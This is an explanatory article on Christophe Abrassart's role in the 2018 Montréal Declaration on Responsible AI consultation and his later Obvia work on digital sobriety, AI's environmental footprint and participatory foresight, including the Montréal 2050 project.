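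### Who took part?

The consultation is usually described as having more than 500 participants and about fifteen workshops. The final report's summary places the workshops within three months, but its introduction spreads them from February to October 2018.

The figures were probably never updated. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018), the project's mid-term report from June, already gave both numbers and the three-month period, so they seem to describe the first phase. That phase began on 16 February with about thirty students, according to Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI. The total for the year was presumably higher.

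The autumn sessions included a workshop at the Canadian Cultural Centre in Paris on 9 October, which Dilhac and Abrassart opened with the computer scientist Laurence Devillers. On 17 October, the Syndicat de la fonction publique et parapublique du Québec (SFPQ), a public-sector union, organised a day in Montreal where about fifty officials and employees from several unions discussed how AI would change work. Abrassart took part with the computer scientist Simon Lacoste-Julien, according to the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI's *Co-construction activities*.

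Dilhac and Abrassart reported almost equal numbers of men and women at the workshops. A large majority of participants had studied beyond secondary school and were aged 19 to 34. This was a weakness by the organisers' own standard, since they had called for the greatest possible diversity of gender, social background, generation and ethnic origin. They had recruited through university networks, partners' websites and social media, but the libraries' own efforts were the most effective at reaching the general public.

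Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran a series of less structured cafés outside the libraries. At one of these smaller events, held in April 2018 at the Maison d'Haïti in Montreal, secondary-school students and retired people discussed a scenario about a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as a way of relating to other people, and about the "touch of love" in a meal. Groups that discussed the same scenario in the other consultations had not raised these points.

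The final report names more than 200 participants who agreed to appear in it. They include Dilhac and several other members of the drafting team, so some of the people who gave their views also helped write the principles from the views collected.

### What did participants ask for?

Participants saw benefits in AI, such as saving time at work, but wanted to develop it cautiously. They most often prioritized responsibility, followed by autonomy and privacy. They took autonomy to mean being able to go against an AI's recommendation and to avoid the technology without becoming socially excluded. Most thought a human should make the final decision when fundamental interests were at stake.

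The participants agreed less about how to balance individual and collective interests. Those at one table said that personal data should belong to the people concerned, who would share it under democratically chosen rules. Another participant asked whether society should require everyone to share their data if the collective benefit depended on it. In a discussion about care robots, someone pointed out that nobody had asked the grandmother what she wanted.

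Every table asked for three things: legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI.

The original seven values also became ten principles. Well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy and responsibility each kept a separate principle. Justice became two principles, equity and the inclusion of diversity, after participants raised both discrimination and the unequal sharing of AI's benefits. Knowledge was no longer a separate principle, and digital literacy moved under autonomy. The three new principles were prudence, solidarity and sustainable development.

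Dilhac and Abrassart traced the principles of prudence and sustainability to concerns that participants had raised, but did not list solidarity among the principles suggested by the workshops. Participants' calls for explainable decisions went into the principle of democratic participation, which requires a justification that the person affected can understand when an AI system makes a decision affecting their life or reputation.

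Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledged that the Declaration drew on expert discussions and the team's own reflection as well as on what participants said. The summaries of participants' views also changed between June and the final report. In June, the organisers reported that a large majority wanted to prevent monopolies and perhaps limit companies' influence through "more coercive and legalistic measures". The final report dropped that phrase and referred only to large companies. It also added the condition about fundamental interests to the demand for human decisions, which brought the demand closer to the Declaration's text. These changes are small, and legal provisions remained among the three common demands, but the final version makes the participants sound slightly more moderate.

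The strongest hint of Abrassart's influence on the content is in the principle of sustainable development, which asks designers to reduce the energy use, emissions and waste of AI equipment over its whole life cycle. These are the terms of ecodesign, his field for more than a decade. The glossary also explains the "rebound effect", where making a product more efficient leads people to use more of it. But participants had raised the environment themselves, and any of the eighteen drafters could have supplied the wording, so his authorship is a guess.

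### Objections to the process

Some participants and observers asked whether the Declaration was a pointless academic exercise, and whether the world needed another statement about AI ethics. Dilhac and Abrassart replied that they wanted to produce recommendations as well as principles, and that public deliberation would give these some democratic legitimacy. They acknowledged that people often forget such reports as soon as they come out. They called for debate where politicians and regulators make decisions, and for a permanent institution to continue the work.

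A more basic objection was that regulating AI means endorsing it. Critics said that the organisers had accepted the view that technology is the answer to social problems, and should put their energy into opposing it. Dilhac and Abrassart took the worry seriously because earlier technologies had given people reasons for distrust. But they argued that criticism alone would not stop or redirect innovation, and they asked the critics to join the deliberation.

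This reply assumes much of what the critics disputed. If AI is coming anyway, the only question left is how to manage it, and the organisers asked workshop participants for measures to support its "responsible deployment". The experts at the table on work noticed this problem and chose technological determinism, the belief that a technology's course is inevitable, as one of their three issues. They thought this belief left too little time for democratic debate. The organisers did leave some room for refusal. When discussing a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses, Dilhac and Abrassart asked whether a society should build one or spend the money on training doctors. Every table would have discussed that question if there had been a third round on what Quebec should decline to build.

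Legal scholars have also criticized the Declaration for treating AI's harms as future risks, separate from the harms of past and present systems. Governments were already using algorithms in areas like policing and border control. A new system that learns from their records can repeat their mistakes, and people who discuss only hypothetical cases may miss this.

The criticism fits the scenarios better than the final text. All eighteen stories take place in 2025, but participants also discussed how biased data could reinforce existing discrimination, and the Declaration's principle of equity says that AI must not reproduce it. The glossary warns that training data can preserve old ways of organising society. However, the discussion tables lacked evidence from real cases. In one scenario, an algorithm gives a woman called Sylvia an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, and a judge must decide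 whether to follow its advice. Courts in the United States were already using such risk scores, and their experience could have helped participants judge what might happen to Sylvia.

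## What has he worked on since 2018, and what does he say about AI?

Since the Declaration, Abrassart has worked on AI mainly through Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies. Obvia has more than 240 member researchers and is funded by the Fonds de recherche du Québec, Quebec's public research funder. Abrassart and Stéphane Roche lead one of its seven research areas, which covers digital sobriety and the socio-ecological transition. This transition refers to changes in how people live and produce things that would keep a society within environmental limits.

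It is unclear when he took up the post, but he held it by December 2024, and he and Roche had co-written the axis's chapter in Obvia's report for that year. He probably still holds it, since Obvia's undated web page *Digital sobriety and socio-ecological transition* names both men as leaders. The axis studies how to design digital systems with less environmental impact and which uses of them deserve priority. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Declaration's first draft, and Marie D. Martel, Abrassart's co-author on the library workshops.

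### Why isn't ecodesign enough?

Digital sobriety means limiting the use of digital technology, including AI, to what is worth its energy, materials and emissions. Abrassart and Roche helped prepare Obvia's briefing note *Pourquoi la sobriété numérique ?* (2024), which contrasts digital sobriety with ecodesign. An ecodesigner tries to make a phone or a data centre less harmful over its life. Someone who practises digital sobriety also asks whether people need a new phone, or whether a task needs AI.

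Abrassart spent the first part of his career on ecodesign. He still considers it necessary but not sufficient, mainly because of the rebound effect, which he and his co-authors described in their 2024 chapter as a "more than proportional" increase in use. If an AI request takes half as much energy as before but people make three times as many requests, total energy use rises by 50 per cent. This is the extreme case of the rebound effect. If people made only 50 per cent more requests, total energy use would fall by a quarter.

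The briefing note supports the case for sobriety with projections by two French agencies, ADEME and the telecoms regulator Arcep. In their scenario of strong sobriety, digital technology's greenhouse gas emissions fall by 45 per cent by 2050. They rise by 183 per cent if society relies on green technology without sobriety, and by 372 per cent if it digitises everything it can. These differences depend heavily on how much technology the agencies assumed people would use in each scenario. Their 2030 sobriety scenario also includes ecodesign, so it doesn't show the effect of sobriety alone.

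### How large is the footprint?

Abrassart and Roche gave more figures in Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The credits list them as responsible for the chapter on sobriety and list no other contributors, so they probably wrote it themselves.

They relied mainly on a 2025 study by ADEME, which, unlike its earlier work, counted the foreign data centres that people in France use. In 2022, digital goods and services accounted for 4.4 per cent of France's carbon footprint, the equivalent of 434 kilograms of carbon dioxide per person. Phones, televisions and other devices produced half of this, data centres 46 per cent and networks 4 per cent. Manufacturing the equipment caused more emissions than using it.

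Abrassart and Roche compared the 434 kilograms with a target of less than two tonnes per person by 2050, which would have to cover food, housing, transport and everything else. At the 2022 level, digital technology would account for more than a fifth of that target. They thought the French results were relevant to Quebec because Quebec, like France, imports much of its equipment and stores some of its data elsewhere.

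The study used data from before the boom in generative AI. For later years, Abrassart and Roche cited the International Energy Agency, which expected data centres to use 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, about double the 2022 figure and four times Quebec's annual use. The agency expected 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. It named cryptocurrencies as well as generative AI among the main causes, and Abrassart and Roche noted that AI companies disclose little data. Their figures are good evidence that digital technology as a whole has a large footprint, but they don't isolate AI's share.

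They also made a moral argument about future generations. Companies build servers to generate entertaining images, which people look at on phones designed to become obsolete. This uses up metals and adds to emissions, and may make it harder for future generations to make essential equipment, such as medical devices, or to live in a temperate climate. They also worried about satellite networks such as Starlink, because collisions and debris could eventually make some orbits unusable.

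This argument depends on being able to tell essential uses from the rest. Medical equipment and throwaway images are easy to classify, but many uses of AI, such as translating a letter or making an advertisement for a small shop, are harder. Abrassart and Roche offered no test for these and instead discussed what citizens would need to know to judge for themselves.

### Eco-digital literacy

They called this "eco-digital literacy", the ability to understand and anticipate the environmental and social effects of digital technology, and to invent ways of living with it that are desirable, fair and within the planet's limits. It combines digital literacy, environmental literacy and "futures literacy", UNESCO's term for understanding how people use ideas about the future to prepare and plan. Abrassart had described futures literacy as a professional skill in his 2022 talk to local authorities,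 and three years later he wanted ordinary citizens to have it too.

Abrassart and Roche thought standards and ecolabels, though useful, leave the problem to experts and overlook users' ideas. Online calculators can estimate a chatbot's emissions but don't help anyone imagine a different way of working. Repair cafés, where people fix their devices together, come closer to what Abrassart and Roche had in mind.

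They were also wary of putting all the responsibility on individuals. They asked how an employer that encourages staff to use generative AI for everything will recognise an employee who does the job equally well with simpler tools. They also cited a Quebec survey in which 34 per cent of people showed "climate information fatigue", a feeling of being overexposed to alarming messages. People who learn a lot about a problem but can do little about it may lose interest.

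To track progress, they suggested a regular survey that would build on existing ones. In one of these, three-quarters of Quebec internet users preferred to buy their phones, computers and tablets new, and only 38 per cent of users waited for a phone to stop working before replacing it. Besides asking what people do with their devices, a survey of eco-digital literacy would have to ask what they understand and whether they could act differently if they wanted to.

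### Conversations in public libraries

Martel is a co-researcher on Obvia's *Deploying eco-digital literacy in Quebec*, a project to bring the idea to public libraries. The plan was for ten pilot workshops in 2024–2025, where citizens would discuss the links between digital technology, AI and the environment. The organisers wanted to share the axis's research with a wide audience and perhaps start a longer partnership between Obvia and the libraries.

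The method is similar to the one used in the Declaration's library cafés. The axis was writing four scenarios about socially innovative digital sobriety in Quebec in 2050, each describing how people might live together if they reorganised their digital lives to respect the planet's limits. After discussing the scenarios, participants would work backwards to identify what Quebec could start in 2025, including public policies, research programmes, new businesses and citizens' initiatives.

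The team promised a report with recommendations, but there are no known results, and it is unclear how many workshops took place. In their 2025 chapter, Abrassart and Roche were still asking how public libraries could help train people in digital sobriety.

The scenarios also limit what can be learned from the workshops. The French agencies' four futures ranged from strong sobriety to rapid technological growth, but the Quebec scenarios are all about sobriety. Participants can compare ways of using less technology, but someone who thinks AI's benefits outweigh its environmental harm has no scenario to defend. The Declaration's workshops, by contrast, had leaned towards deploying AI.

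### The case for participatory foresight

Abrassart and Martel presented their approach on 12 March 2025, at an Obvia webinar about discussing AI with people who are new to it. According to Nantel (2025), in *Participation publique dans les projets d'IA et de numérique*, Abrassart recommended participatory foresight (also called prospective codesign) for complex subjects where people have to anticipate uncertain consequences. He described foresight as "a sort of detour through the future", distinct from both forecasting and science fiction.

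He had made the same distinction in 2022, with pictures of a weather map, a navigation app and the film *Blade Runner 2049*. He argued that the future results from what people do together and is not fixed in advance.

At the webinar, he showed a diagram that contrasted current problems with future or unknown ones, and public consultation with codesign. In prospective codesign, people design something together for a future they don't yet understand. Ordinary codesign usually starts from a known need, such as a new library building.

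The diagram also included Montreal's public consultation office and citizens' conferences, where a small group typically studies a question and writes a joint opinion.

Real problems often belong in more than one of these categories, as the future of the Parc Jean-Drapeau did. A proposed data centre could raise unfamiliar questions about AI in 2050 and ordinary ones about next year's water and electricity. Foresight would help with the questions about AI, but the neighbours would still need to be heard about the water and electricity.

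Nantel, Obvia's adviser on public participation, said participatory foresight works particularly well with non-experts. The webinars included examples, such as the Declaration, but no comparison with other methods. Geneviève Baril, a public management researcher who spoke at another session, warned that people become distrustful and lose interest when officials ignore the results of a consultation. This is a particular risk for foresight because its proposals can be years away from any decision.

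Another method in Abrassart's diagram was a "tribunal of future generations". Obvia has also tried something similar with its "AI Trial", which put a fictional company, WeLive AI, on trial for serious and lasting damage to the environment. More than 200 people took part. The trial is part of the axis's programme, but Abrassart's role in it is unknown.

### Montréal 2050

In 2020–2021, Abrassart's lab used participatory foresight with Montreal's planning and mobility department to explore what a carbon-neutral Montreal might look like in 2050. The city wanted help with a new land use and mobility plan, which would guide decisions about housing, transport and public space.

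The project had three stages. The lab first studied trends and possible breaks with them, and developed visions of 2050. It then held twelve workshops where participants used scenarios to come up with ideas. Finally, backcasting workshops turned those ideas into concepts that could inspire the plan.

The lab built four scenarios around two choices. The first was between regulation by the city and a more liberal approach. The second was between limiting each person's greenhouse gas emissions to one tonne a year and allowing 2.5 tonnes, with offsets elsewhere. The scenarios were "Optimised Big Data", "Global Eco Lab", a city of self-reliant and resilient neighbourhoods, and a city based on circular materials and services that replace ownership.

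The big-data scenario appears to describe a city that uses large amounts of data to run more efficiently. It was one of four options, so participants could compare it with cities organised around something else.

In one of the resulting concepts, Abrassart's work on cities closely resembles his work on AI. The lab observed that electrifying vehicles was the dominant way to cut transport emissions, but that larger cars and urban sprawl threatened to cancel out the gains. It suggested ultra-light electric vehicles, somewhere between a bicycle and a car, and public places near home where people could work without commuting. As with data centres, the lab wanted both to improve the technology and to reduce how much people needed it.

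Ville de Montréal's *Aperçu des propositions* describes "imagining possible futures" as the second stage of preparing the plan, and its timeline includes foresight workshops with civil society. The city adopted the plan in June 2025. Ville de Montréal's *2050 Land Use and Mobility Plan* lists four principles: ecological transition and biodiversity, urban health and safety, social and territorial equity, and cultural vitality and design quality.

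These fit the lab's ideas, but are broad enough to have come from many people. The city also held workshops on lessons from the past, major trends and visions of the future (Hill+Knowlton Strategies, *Ateliers d'idéation du Projet de ville*, 2021). It is unclear whether these workshops overlapped with the lab's twelve. To establish the lab's influence, someone would have to trace a particular proposal, such as the ultra-light vehicles, into the adopted plan.

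Kollectif's copy of the programme for the Biosphère's 2026 lecture series on design and energy lists Scherrer as a participant, but not Abrassart.

### What should governments do?

Abrassart's clearest public positions on regulation concern devices and public spending. The 2024 briefing note he helped prepare recommends stronger laws against obsolescence and "polluter pays" measures to discourage people from buying products that don't last. It also recommends that governments consider digital sobriety when funding AI development and writing national AI strategies. Quebec had already passed a law in 2023 requiring manufacturers and retailers to provide spare parts and reasonably priced repairs.

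The note also advises public employees to use an ordinary search engine where possible, and to word their requests carefully when they need a chatbot, to avoid repeating them. This advice is easy to follow but puts the burden on individuals, which Abrassart and Roche warned against the following year. The funding conditions could matter more, because they would affect which systems developers build.

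In the 2025 chapter, Abrassart and Roche asked how Quebec could support businesses that develop simpler, less technology-intensive solutions, and whether it could hold foresight workshops and citizens' conferences on its digital future. Elsewhere in the report, Obvia's director general, Lyse Langlois, criticised the broader lack of AI regulation. Abrassart appears to have said nothing publicly about the safety or alignment of advanced AI.
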